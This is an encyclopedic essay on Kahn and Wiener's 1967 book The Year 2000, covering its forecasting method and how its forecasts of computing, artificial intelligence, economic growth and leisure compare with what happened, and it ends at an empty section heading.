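# Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener's The Year 2000 (1967) and its forecast of machine intelligence

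## The authors, the commission and the forecasting method

*The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* is a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank outside New York City. In 431 pages, they described what the world's population, wealth, great powers and machines might look like at the end of the century. The best-known part is a list of one hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by 2000, many of them in computing. They put "true" artificial intelligence first on a second list of twenty-five less likely possibilities, with roughly even odds. Martin (2012), in *Anthony J. Wiener, Forecaster of the Future, Is Dead at 81*, called the book's publication a milestone in the futurism fad of the 1960s.

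### Kahn and Wiener

Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force. He became notorious for arguing in detail that a thermonuclear war could happen and that people could survive it (Fosbrook, 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*). He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned from military strategy to the long-range future in the mid-1960s (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

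Wiener (1930–2012), the less famous of the two, had a Harvard law degree. He joined Hudson's research staff as a founding member in the summer of 1961 and chaired its Research Management Council. He later spent two years in the Nixon White House working on urban policy as an aide to Daniel Patrick Moynihan. He then taught technology management for many years at what became the Polytechnic Institute of New York University, was an editor of the journal *Technology in Society* for three decades, and consulted for NASA, Shell Oil and the Stanford Research Institute. Readers who know the surname from computing are probably thinking of Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the mathematician who founded cybernetics and also wrote about automation.

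Max Singer, another Hudson co-founder, described the partnership in *Hudson Institute Mourns the Loss of Founding Member Anthony J. Wiener*. Wiener's office was between Singer's and Kahn's. Kahn had a knack for making ideas sound wild or outrageous, and Wiener would show how the same ideas followed from facts that people already accepted. Singer thought this made Hudson's work "more civilized and academically respectable", which mattered for this project because the client was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

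### The Commission on the Year 2000

The book began as working papers for a commission. In January 1964 Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, wrote to the president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences proposing a commission to draw up an "Agenda for the Year 2000". Frank hoped it would lead to a new social philosophy. The Academy liked the idea, the Carnegie Corporation paid for it, and the sociologist Daniel Bell chaired the commission.

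Bell's aims were more modest, as he explained in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus* that published the commission's first papers. He was appalled that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty, urban decay and air pollution as if these were new, when earlier research could have given them years of warning. He wanted a body that would spot such problems while there was still some choice about what to do. A planning group met at Columbia University in the fall of 1965, and the full commission of about thirty people first met on October 22–24 of that year.

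Kahn was a member of the commission, which decided that it needed "baselines", a compilation of likely and possible developments to argue from, and asked him to produce them. (Singer remembered Kahn agreeing to the Academy job in about 1963, before Frank had proposed the commission. Singer may have been thinking of Hudson's earlier work on the future, since Muehlhauser describes the book as five years of that work cobbled together.) At the same time, several other contributors, including the economist Wassily Leontief and the strategist Fred Charles Iklé, wrote papers on what can go wrong in forecasting.

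Bell sided with the cautious group. "There do not exist today any reliable methods of prediction or forecasting", he wrote in Daedalus, adding that this was true even in technology. He also understood that people would make spectacular predictions anyway because the press wanted them. Seventy pages later in the same issue, Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred areas in which technological innovation "will almost certainly occur".

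### The multifold trend

That list sits inside an essay in which Kahn and Wiener set out their whole method in under thirty pages. They started from what they called the basic, long-term "multifold trend", a bundle of thirteen tendencies in Western society that they thought very likely to continue for at least another thirty-three years:

1. Cultures become more "Sensate", a word they took from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin for a worldly, empirical, pleasure-seeking outlook.
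2. Elites become bourgeois, bureaucratic, meritocratic and democratic (and perhaps nationalistic; the authors put a question mark here).
3. Scientific and technological knowledge accumulates.
4. Institutions such as research laboratories make change routine.
5. Industry and modern ways of life spread over the world.
6. People get richer and, more recently, have more leisure.
7. Population grows.
8. Farming, fishing, forestry, hunting and mining matter less.
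9. Cities grow, and will soon merge into giant urban regions.
10. Literacy and education spread.
11. The capacity for mass destruction increases.
12. The tempo of change increases.
13. All of these trends become more universal.

The list is strange because it mixes trends that statisticians can count and extrapolate, such as population and literacy, with a trend toward "Sensate" culture, which nobody can extrapolate from counts. The evidence for that trend is an interpretation of several centuries of painting, religion and government, and Kahn and Wiener themselves recommended treating such theories as metaphors that might suggest possibilities.

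The long view also obscures major interruptions. Kahn and Wiener classed the Reformation, the Puritan era, Stalinism and Hitlerism as currents running against the Sensate trend, which in their account resumed afterwards. In a lecture at Tufts University, recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, Kahn traced the multifold trend back about a thousand years and cheerfully acknowledged this defect. He said that from his lofty position he did not much distinguish the ebbs from the flows, though anyone caught in an ebb would notice it. A trend broad enough to include the Third Reich as an ebb may well be real, but it is of very little use in planning for any particular thirty-three-year period.

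### Thirty-three years at a time

Kahn and Wiener next sorted events into blocks of a third of a century, beginning in 1900, and asked what a sensible person would have projected at the start of each. They described the world of 1900 as Western-dominated, optimistic and confident in parliaments, Christianity and progress. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Soviet Union, the Great Depression and Fascism. The years from 1933 to 1966 brought another world war, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, decolonization, the Cold War and a Chinese atom bomb.

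Kahn and Wiener conceded that probably no person or research group speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this. In effect, they had tested their method on the only two earlier periods they considered, and it had failed both times.

Kahn and Wiener expected the last third of the twentieth century to go better than the first two, mostly for economic reasons. They believed that governments, both capitalist and Communist, were learning how to keep their economies stable and growing, and they said they would have been less optimistic otherwise. In the book they offered to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third would hold fewer big surprises than either of the others. They also wondered whether the study had taught them this optimism or whether they had just got used to their own assumptions. They would probably have won the bet, since the years from 1967 to 2000 had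 plenty of surprises but no world war and nothing like the Depression.

### Baselines and the surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener then drew statistical baselines, where they could, for population, literacy, energy, military strength and gross national product (GNP, roughly the total output of a country's residents). For each of the ten largest powers, they plotted GNP against population in 1965 and drew an ellipse around the values the country might reasonably reach in 2000. The ellipses were large. The American one ran from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, and their "best estimate" was close to the top of that range.

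Kahn and Wiener used the baselines and the multifold trend to build a "surprise-free projection", which they defined as the projection that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Such a projection, they wrote, "could be 'most probable' and still be quite improbable". If there were a thousand ways things could go, the surprise-free one might have a chance well below one in a hundred and still be more likely than each of the other 999.

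A surprise-free projection also differs from what economists called a naive projection, in which current tendencies simply continue. It includes the evidence and theory that already lead informed people to expect a trend to change. Kahn and Wiener give the example of world population. Their naive projection for 2000 was about 7.2 billion people, and their surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion. The actual number, by United Nations estimates, was about 6.1 billion.

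| | People in 2000 | Implied growth per year from 1965 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive projection | 7.2 billion | about 2.2% | 18% too high |
| Surprise-free projection | 6.4 billion | about 1.9% | 5% too high |
| Actual | 6.1 billion | about 1.7% | |

The growth rates start from the 1965 population of roughly 3.3 billion. Kahn and Wiener assumed that population growth would slow in most countries. It did, and that one judgment removed nearly three quarters of the error. The method worked best here, on a large, slowly changing quantity that depends on billions of separate decisions.

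The population forecasts for individual countries are less accurate than the world total. They add up to about 6.27 billion, which does not quite match the book's own total, and some of the errors cancel. Kahn and Wiener forecast 320 million people for the United States, but the 2000 census counted 281 million. Their figure for Pakistan, which still included what is now Bangladesh, was roughly 50 million too low. Their forecasts of 1.3 billion for China and 1 billion for India were both close.

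Wiener made a naive projection himself in March 1968, when he stood in for Kahn at a Democratic women's club in Washington. According to a newspaper account quoted in Ghosts of DC's *A Fascinating Look Back at the Democratic Women's Club in 1968*, he said that Indonesia, at its current rate of development, would need six centuries to match the rise in living standards that the United States had achieved since its industrial revolution. Indonesia's economy was then at the start of three decades of fast growth.

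### The Standard World, its variations and scenarios

Each projection covered one variable, so Kahn and Wiener combined the most likely ones into a coherent picture of the world, filled in the detail, and called the result the Standard World. They acknowledged in Daedalus that over long periods the curve of probabilities often looks flat, with no course of events clearly more likely than the others, and that anyone who wants to explore predictions must to some extent "make them up".

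Around the Standard World they arranged eight "canonical variations", in three families:

| Family | General character | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Peaceful and prosperous, with arms control and political coordination | Oriented to stability; oriented to development |
| More inward-looking | Almost as peaceful and prosperous, with little coordination | Communist movement eroded; democratic morale eroded, with some Communist dynamism; dynamic Europe or Japan |
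| Greater disarray | Troubled and violent, but without a large central war | Communist movement eroded; Communist movement dynamic, with some erosion of democratic morale; dynamic Europe or Japan |

The last tool is the scenario, a hypothetical sequence of events written out to show how a situation might come about and where somebody could have acted differently. Kahn brought the technique from his military work, where he used it to show the Air Force that there were many paths to a nuclear war with the Soviets and many possible outcomes. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios*, compares Kahn's scenarios to the synopsis of a play or film and notes that he saw no use for probabilities in them. The scenarios in *The Year 2000* include a collapse of NATO, a nuclear exchange and its aftermath, a left-wing European union, and an America that overcommits itself abroad and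 then withdraws.

The eight variations and their accompanying scenarios covered a narrower range than their number suggests, because Kahn and Wiener varied the politics and mostly held the rest fixed. In every world they assumed more or less sustained economic growth among all the major nations, with the ten largest powers developing roughly as their chart of ellipses showed. They thought it reasonable, but not inevitable, that a more integrated world would grow faster than one in disarray, and did not pursue the point. They also assumed few and minor frontier changes, if any, among the "old" nations, meaning the fifty-five or so that had existed more or less continuously since the First World War.

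### What the method left out

These assumptions led to errors in the forecast for the Soviet Union. In the Standard World, the country still exists in 2000, with 350 million people, and is in the second-richest group of countries alongside Italy, Israel and Australia. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the fifteen states that replaced it had a combined population of about 290 million in 2000, about 60 million fewer than forecast.

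Kahn and Wiener expected some relative decline of both superpowers, and two of their eight variations have an eroded Communist movement. But their assumptions about growth and frontiers kept the end of the Soviet state out of both the variations and the Standard World. The stability of the system also depended partly on the Soviet Union, since they expected Washington and Moscow to keep the peace by intervening "judiciously" wherever something threatened the balance. East Germany, which they listed among the coming intermediate powers, had ceased to exist by the end of 1990.

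Kahn and Wiener left out shocks deliberately, since a surprise-free projection excludes them by definition. They printed a list of these exclusions, which included war, revolution, famine, depression, a revival of Fascism and new mass movements. The list also included an economically dynamic China growing at 10 percent a year, which is close to its actual growth rate from about 1980 onward. They wrote that it would be "very surprising" if any thirty-three-year period failed to produce many political and technological surprises. They suggested that a skeptical reader might find the projection useful chiefly as a norm to compare with and disagree with.

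In The Year 2000, Kahn and Wiener insisted that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Daniel Bell likewise described the book in his introduction as an effort "to sketch the constraints of social choice". Wiener described its purpose as "reducing the role of thoughtlessness". Kahn told an audience at Tufts that the trouble with using such studies to guide policy was that "we just don't do the studies that well".

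The denial is harder to accept for the book as a whole. Muehlhauser counted hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions, and concluded that the disclaimer covers the broad pictures of the world but not the many specific claims. That seems right, because calling an innovation almost certain, or giving odds on it, is predicting. Newspapers also treated the work as prediction. The essay in Daedalus had half-jokingly named three future urban regions "Boswash", "Chipitts" and "Sansan". *Year 2000*, an article in the New Zealand daily the *Press* in August 1967, two months before the book was due out, reported that Wiener "predicted" almost half of all Americans would live in them.

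## What the book forecast for computers and machine intelligence

Kahn and Wiener listed one hundred very likely innovations, twenty-five less likely ones and ten "far-out" possibilities, including antigravity, interstellar travel and the routine use of extrasensory perception. Computers appear throughout the first list, and "true" artificial intelligence is on the second, just above controlled fusion.

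### How sure they were of the hundred

Kahn and Wiener explained the order of the hundred innovations in Daedalus. They thought most readers would accept the first twenty-five as progress. They considered the next twenty-five controversial and thought governments might do better to discourage some of them. They included the last fifty partly because these were interesting and partly to show that a list of a hundred such items was fairly easy to produce, even though the list was meant to contain near-certainties.

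The stated level of confidence also moved around. In Daedalus Kahn and Wiener introduced the list with the words "almost certainly", but the heading they gave it was only "One Hundred Technical Innovations Likely in the Next Thirty-Three Years". In the book, a few months later, "likely" had become "very likely". The book also has a more careful gloss, which Muehlhauser quotes. For each item, Kahn and Wiener wrote, one could find "a responsible opinion" arguing for a great likelihood of success before 2000, and they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these opinions themselves. So they reserved the right to disbelieve five or ten of their own entries, without saying which. (One hopes that number 87, programmed dreams, was among them.)

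### The computing entries

Ten of the computing entries are fairly easy to compare with the world of 2000:

| No. | Forecast | Situation in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cheap one-of-a-kind design and purchasing through computer analysis and automated production | Partly true: buyers could configure a PC online, but real one-offs were still expensive |
| 28 | General use of automation and "cybernation" (automation directed by computers) in management and production | True of large firms in rich countries |
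| 29 | Centralized or automatically interconnected personal and business records | Mostly true, through many separate databases |
| 55 | Extensive use of robots and machines "slaved" to humans | True in factories, rare elsewhere |
| 57 | Universal, automated, real-time credit, audit and banking | True of card payments and cash machines, not of audit |
| 71 | Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | True |
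| 74 | Pervasive business use of computers to store, process and retrieve information | True |
| 75 | Time-shared computers available to homes and businesses on a metered basis | Existed, but the personal computer had overtaken them |
| 81 | Personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", and other pocket electronics | True |
| 84 | Home computers to "run" the household and communicate with the outside world | True of communication, not of running the household |

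This is a good record. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that an expert panel later rated the computing and communication forecasts about 80% correct. Kahn and Wiener worried about both surveillance and automation, so they placed entries 28 and 29 in the controversial group.

This is partly because many of these things already existed in 1967. Universities had time-shared computers, doctors carried pagers, American Airlines took reservations by computer, and a commercial communications satellite was in orbit over the Atlantic. For these entries, Kahn and Wiener only had to forecast that an expensive technology would become cheap and spread. Entry 84 was a much bolder forecast, because a small computer in 1967 cost about as much as a house and few people in the industry imagined that a family would want one. According to the US Census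 Bureau, 51 percent of American households had a computer by August 2000.

In entry 75, Kahn and Wiener expected most people to get computing power through a wire and pay by use, much as they paid for electricity. Daniel Bell similarly forecast in Daedalus a national "computer-utility system" with tens of thousands of terminals connected to giant central machines. Instead, by 2000 Americans owned well over a hundred million personal computers, each more powerful than the central machines Bell had in mind. Metered computing did return after 2000 as cloud services, and companies now sell access to AI models by the amount of text processed.

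Kahn and Wiener also listed most of the components of the internet, but no entry combines them into one network that anybody could publish on. Entry 71 covers communication links, entry 72 covers retrieving library material and news over a wire, entry 75 covers "interconnected" public computers, and entry 84 covers home computers.

### The computer as collaborator

Entry 76 is the most ambitious computing forecast among the book's hundred forecasts. Kahn and Wiener expected widespread use of computers for "intellectual and professional assistance", including translation, teaching, literary research, medical diagnosis, traffic control, crime detection, computation, design and analysis. They added that computers would serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator".

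These examples differ greatly in difficulty. Computers had done computation from the start, and Toronto already had computer-controlled traffic lights. Kahn and Wiener listed translation first, although a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reported in November 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The US government cut funding for machine translation after the report.

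Entry 76 had come partly true by 2000. Engineers designed cars and airliners on computers, and police searched fingerprint databases. Free web translation gave readers the gist of a foreign page, though with many errors, some of them comical. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) noted that expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by specialists, were useful in narrow fields such as medical information and the maintenance of complex machinery. Except perhaps for search engines, nothing resembled a general collaborator.

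The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already proposed such a collaborator in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, frame the questions and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, but expected an interim first in which people and computers did their best thinking together. He said this interim might last ten years or five hundred. Kahn and Wiener's lists imply the same sequence, since the collaborator is very likely by 2000 and "true" artificial intelligence has only about an even chance.

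### Computer performance and its limits

Kahn and Wiener supported their optimism about machine intelligence mainly with a growth rate. They measured a computer's power by dividing the size of its memory by the time it needed to add two numbers. They estimated that, by this measure, computers had improved tenfold every two or three years over the previous fifteen.

Over thirty-three years, the slower rate would multiply computer power by 10^(33/3), or a hundred billion, and the faster rate by 10^(33/2), or about thirty quadrillion. Kahn and Wiener allowed that growth might slow considerably, but they thought there would still be room for an improvement of five to ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of between a hundred thousand and ten billion.

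These numbers look extreme compared with the historical growth in computer performance. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* estimates that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. Kahn and Wiener's upper figure for a third of a century is hundreds of times larger than that.

However, the two measures are different. Dividing memory by add time is the same as multiplying memory by speed, and both of these were growing exponentially, so Kahn and Wiener's measure grows much faster than speed alone. The fastest computer of 1967, the Control Data 6600, performed about three million operations a second and had about a megabyte of memory. The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do "a few million MIPS", or a few trillion instructions a second, according to Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer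 hardware match the human brain?*, and had roughly a terabyte of memory. Speed and memory had therefore each grown about a millionfold. Multiplied together, they give a factor of about a trillion in thirty-one years, or tenfold every two and a half years or so, which is right in the middle of Kahn and Wiener's range. (This treats the thousands of processors in a supercomputer as one very fast adder. The add time of a single processor fell far less.)

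Kahn and Wiener concluded from the growth rate that people should distrust confident claims about what computers could never do, such as that a computer cannot create anything its designer did not put in. They thought that by 2000 computers would probably equal or beat people at some of the abilities that seem most distinctively human, perhaps including artistic ones. They left open whether computers had inherent limits, and added that it would be one of the century's most important discoveries if machines proved unable to match certain human abilities.

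I think the weak point is easy to see, and it is not the growth rate.

A machine a trillion times more powerful will run the programs of 1967 much faster, but it will get the same answers. Machine intelligence also requires finding the right programs, and nobody had a growth rate for that progress. Moravec estimated that 100 million MIPS would match the human brain, which put the supercomputers of 1998 within a factor of about fifty. But Moravec saw no prospect of anyone using a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI research would have to wait for computing power to get cheaper.

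### "True" artificial intelligence at even odds

Kahn and Wiener described the less likely list as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes the factor of five to apply to the odds, which seems the natural reading. An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1, so the range runs from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*):

- At 1 to 5, the probability is 1/6, or about 17%.
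- At 1 to 1, it is 1/2.
- At 5 to 1, it is 5/6, or about 83%.

This range is so wide that it hardly constrains a single forecast. Somebody who gives "true" AI a 17% chance by 2000 should plan very differently from somebody who gives it an 83% chance, yet Kahn and Wiener's odds cover both. Neither the success nor the failure of AI by 2000 could have shown the odds to be wrong. The range can only be tested across the whole list of twenty-five possibilities, where it implies that between four and twenty-one should have happened by 2000.

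The other difficulty is the word "true", which Kahn and Wiener put in quotation marks and did not define. They presumably meant more than skill at a few human-like tasks, since they already considered that likely. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied famous AI predictions, uses "true AI" for a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance", and Kahn and Wiener probably meant something close to this. But a reader in 1967 could equally have taken "true" to require consciousness, originality, or only the ability to hold a conversation, and the probability of achieving each would be different.

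Better definitions of machine intelligence were available. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a program holds a typed conversation with a human judge, and had guessed that by about 2000 programs would fool the judge 30% of the time after five minutes. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published a survey in which they polled panels of experts repeatedly, showing them the group's earlier answers between rounds. They asked when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150. The median answer was 1990, which was too early, but the question was specific enough to make the error clear.

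### What AI researchers were forecasting

Kahn and Wiener look cautious beside the people building the machines. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001), Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967, the year the book came out, Marvin Minsky of MIT said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

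The mathematician I. J. Good made a more careful guess in 1959, which Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes. He thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a hundred years. If it was, he expected it to take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. He also expected that people could set such a machine to designing a better one. His forecast improved on Simon's and Minsky's by treating whether it would happen separately from when, although his dates were still far too early.

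Businesses and the press had picked up the same expectations. *New York Prophecies* (Barbrook, 2004) reports that IBM presented its mainframes at the 1964 New York World's Fair as prototypes of thinking machines. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) told *Fortune* readers that computers could already learn "after a fashion" and described a widespread fear that they would leave most people in a humiliatingly inferior role. Even odds by 2000 was a restrained estimate compared with these claims.

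### Machine intelligence in 2000

It was still too optimistic. Computers in 2000 had some impressive achievements, all of them narrow:

- **Chess.** IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Ray Kurzweil, who had calculated that this would happen in 1998, pointed out in Partisan Review (2000) that chess is only one intelligent activity and does not represent the breadth of human intelligence.
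- **Mathematics.** In 1996 software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open for some sixty years. The laboratory's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on it.
- **Speech.** Kurzweil also described in Partisan Review how developers had trained speech recognition software on ten thousand hours of recordings, correcting its mistakes until it did "a pretty good job".

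Deep Blue and the Argonne software could each do only the task they were built for, and no program came close to Turing's 30%. In October 2000, Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on the future of computing. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that most of the panel were optimists who expected a machine like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, within fifty years. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener had given "true" AI an even chance of arriving within thirty-three years.

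### Machine intelligence in December 2026

The speech software was the best guide to later progress. Researchers made most of that progress by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, once computing power had become cheap enough, as Moravec had said it must.

In December 2026, general-purpose AI models translate, tutor, search the scientific literature, suggest diagnoses and write software, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. More than a billion people use AI. Entry 76 now fairly describes everyday life, about a quarter of a century late, and "to some degree" looks like an understatement.

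Kahn and Wiener did not define "true" artificial intelligence, so whether any of this qualifies depends on the definition used. Today's models can read and answer the sort of questions that Gordon and Helmer asked about. If "true" means matching people across the full range of intellectual work, leading researchers still place it in the future, though some expect it within two or three years. The models are much better at problems with checkable answers than at open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

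## Growth, leisure and the dangers of new technology

Kahn and Wiener expected cybernation to raise productivity across the economy. Their forecast depended on large gains, because they thought the richest countries would be several times richer by 2000 and that people there might work far fewer hours.

### Five classes of income

Until two or three centuries ago, Kahn and Wiener wrote in Daedalus, no large society had ever produced more than the equivalent of $200 a year for each of its people. Industrialization broke that ceiling. They sorted the countries of 2000 into five classes by output per head, in 1965 dollars:

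| Class | Output per head | Countries they expected to find there in 2000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preindustrial | $50–200 | Most of Africa, parts of Asia and the Arab world (with some slightly richer small countries) | 750 million |
| Partially industrialized | $200–600 | China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria | 3,100 million |
| Industrial | $600–1,500 | Parts of Latin America, East Asia and the Arab world | 500 million |
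| Mass-consumption | $1,500–4,000 | Spain, Greece, Turkey, Mexico, Taiwan, South Korea | 620 million |
| Postindustrial | $4,000–16,000 | United States, Canada, Japan, most of Western Europe, the Soviet Union | 1,295 million |

Kahn and Wiener said they would not care to defend the exact ranking of countries, but some of their predictions were very good. South Korea produced only about $100 a head in 1965. By 2000 it produced somewhere between $2,500 and $3,000 in 1965 dollars, well within the class they had chosen for it. Russia produced about $400 a head in 2000, also in 1965 dollars and at market exchange rates, which was three classes below the one they had predicted for the Soviet Union.

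Postindustrial society was the new element in this scheme. Kahn told his audience at Tufts that it would be at least as big as the only two interesting events he had noticed in human history, the beginning of agriculture and the industrial revolution. He also warned them against people who imagined a grander "post-economic" culture at $50,000 to $200,000 per person. He thought that was another century away, and that even then some family would feel deprived because it could not afford a vacation on Uranus.

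Kahn and Wiener took the term "postindustrial" from Daniel Bell and listed the features of such a society. Most people would work in services, including services to other services. Cybernation would be widespread, education would continue through life, and there would be "an effective floor on income and welfare". Efficiency would no longer be a primary consideration, the drive to work and get ahead would weaken, and business firms would no longer be the main source of innovation. They thought the income a country needed to become postindustrial would vary. In Britain or Scandinavia $4,000 a head would be enough, but Americans would need more because they expected more from their economy.

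The United States of 2000 had some of these features. About four fifths of its workers were in services, but it had no general income floor. Richard Nixon proposed one for families in 1969, in a plan largely the work of Wiener's White House boss, Moynihan. The House passed the plan but the Senate did not, and in 1996 Congress put time limits on cash welfare. The forecast about business was wrong too. The federal government paid for roughly two thirds of American research and development in 1965, but by 2000 companies paid for that share.

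### The American economy in 2000

American output was $692 billion in 1965. Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for 2000 was close to $4,000 billion, the top of their range. The Press simply reported that Americans could expect "four trillion dollars".

The implied growth rate is the thirty-fifth root of the ratio between the two years, minus one. For the high case that is (4,000/692)^(1/35) − 1, or about 5%. The actual figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, converted to 1965 dollars:

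| | Output in 2000 | Growth per year | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | under $1,500 billion | 2.2% | under $5,000 |
| High case, near the best estimate | nearly $4,000 billion | 5% | over $15,000 |
| Actual | about $2,200 billion | 3.3% | about $7,700 |

The true figure fell within the forecast range, but the best estimate was nearly twice as high. The American economy had grown by more than 5% a year since 1961, so the high case amounted to assuming that one of the best booms in the country's history would last another thirty-three years. Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Even so, output per head of $7,700 was more than double the 1965 level and well within the postindustrial class.

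### The 1,100-hour year

Kahn and Wiener's best-remembered social forecast is that Americans would have thirteen weeks of vacation. Writers usually present it as an unconditional prediction. Surowiecki (2005), in *No Work and No Play*, writes that Kahn predicted this and a four-day work week by the end of the century.

The book itself has several figures, which Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, traced to their pages. Kahn and Wiener started from an average of about 2,000 hours a year for Americans who worked more or less full-time. Their figures for 2000 were:

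- 1,700 to 1,900 hours if postwar trends continued
- 1,600 hours in one scenario
- 1,100 hours in a scenario for a "leisure-oriented" society, with 147 working days and 218 days off
- "substantially below 1,500", and possibly below 1,000, if people went back to taking productivity gains as free time

Kahn and Wiener thought the last of these conditions "seems probable". As Veal points out, they gave no basis for this, and they had just observed that Americans had taken very little of their postwar productivity gains as leisure.

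Kahn was less careful in person. He told the Commission on the Year 2000 that extrapolating working hours "naively" gave a norm of 1,100 a year, or roughly a thirty-hour week with thirteen weeks off. It is hard to see what he was extrapolating. Surowiecki says that hours fell by almost 25% between 1900 and 1950, which is a little under 0.6% a year. Another thirty-five years at that rate would reduce 2,000 hours to about 1,640. To reach 1,100, hours would have to fall by 1.7% a year, about three times as fast.

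The 1,100-hour working year is also hard to reconcile with a $4,000 billion economy. Suppose the number of workers grew in line with the population, which Kahn and Wiener expected to rise from 195 million to 320 million. If each worked 1,100 hours instead of 2,000, total hours would fall by about 10%. Output per hour would then have to rise more than sixfold, or about 5.5% a year, to produce $4,000 billion. Veal infers that they assumed about 3%. At that rate, the 1,100-hour year would give an economy of roughly $1,750 billion, not far above their low case.

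### "Catastrophic" leisure

Kahn worried about how the vacations would affect Americans. He told the commission that leisure "could be catastrophic for us" because the United States was a vocation-oriented society. He expected Europe to adjust easily because it had a tradition of the gentleman, but he thought an American with leisure was "a man at loose ends" who would need a generation longer to get used to it.

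Worry about leisure was respectable in the 1960s, though it sounds eccentric now. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* quoted an IBM economist who expected automation to bring a twenty-hour week, perhaps within a century, and described more radical prophets who thought as little as 2% of the work force might eventually have jobs. Veal also quotes the physicist Dennis Gabor, who named three great dangers to civilization: nuclear war, overpopulation and the Age of Leisure. He thought people would at least know what to do about the first two.

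Kahn and Wiener described the leisured society class by class. The lower middle class would support a huge market in sports, fads and mass entertainment, with drive-in churches and a "museum-o-rama". Some of its members would take second jobs in their free time. The upper middle class would live like the landed gentry of the previous century, travelling a good deal and entertaining lavishly. Seventy or eighty percent of people might become gentlemen of a sort, serious about chess, languages or music. Many of the young would be self-indulgent or alienated.

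At the commission Kahn also described a "beatnik" America, in which 45% of people would work the normal thirty-hour week and 10% would reject middle-class life altogether. Another 15% would work long hours out of compulsion, "like the directors of the Hudson Institute". That last group did appear, as he predicted. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) cites a study in which highly educated men lost 1.2 hours of leisure a week between 1985 and 2007.

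### Why output grew and hours barely fell

Everybody else's working year also failed to shorten as forecast. *Shortage of Leisure* uses the Current Population Survey, the government's main household survey of work, to show that full-time workers worked between 42 and 44 hours a week from 1970 to 2000, with a small increase over the period. At 43 hours a week for 48 weeks, they worked a little over 2,000 hours a year, which was Kahn and Wiener's starting figure.

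The slowdown in productivity, which Veal suggests as a reason, explains part of this, because it left less to divide between income and free time than Kahn and Wiener had assumed. But output still rose to about 3.2 times its 1965 level, while the number of people with jobs rose from 71 million to 137 million, so output per worker grew by about 64%. An average American worker in 2000 could therefore have matched a 1965 worker's annual output in roughly 1,200 hours (2,000 divided by 1.64), which would have allowed something close to Kahn's vacations. Americans instead took nearly all of the gain as a higher standard of living.

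Several people had predicted this. In 1967, the year *The Year 2000* was published, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that the average industrial work week had barely changed in thirty years while real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. He blamed advertising, which kept people wanting more things. Gilbert Burck, the *Fortune* writer who had described the fear of thinking machines in 1964, argued in 1970 that the hours saved in making goods would go into providing services, where productivity is harder to raise. The leisure sociologist Dumazedier found Kahn's forecasts too linear and too optimistic.

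Kahn himself offered part of the explanation. He told the Tufts audience that people judge whether they are poor by comparing themselves with their fathers, brothers and neighbors, not with a Rockefeller. If that is right, a worker whose neighbors are all getting richer has little reason to feel rich enough to work less, and rising national income will do little to shorten the working week.

The other large change was that more women had jobs. About 39% of American women were in the labor force in 1965 and about 60% in 2000. This allowed output to grow quickly without making anyone's working day much longer, but it left many families with less free time than before. *Shortage of Leisure* cites a 1999 report in which the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that parents had twenty-two fewer hours a week to spend at home than in 1969, mostly because more mothers had jobs.

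Kahn's contrast with Europe has held up better than his numbers. According to the OECD, workers in Germany, including part-timers, averaged slightly under 1,500 hours in 2000, compared with more than 1,800 in the United States.

### The controversial twenty-five

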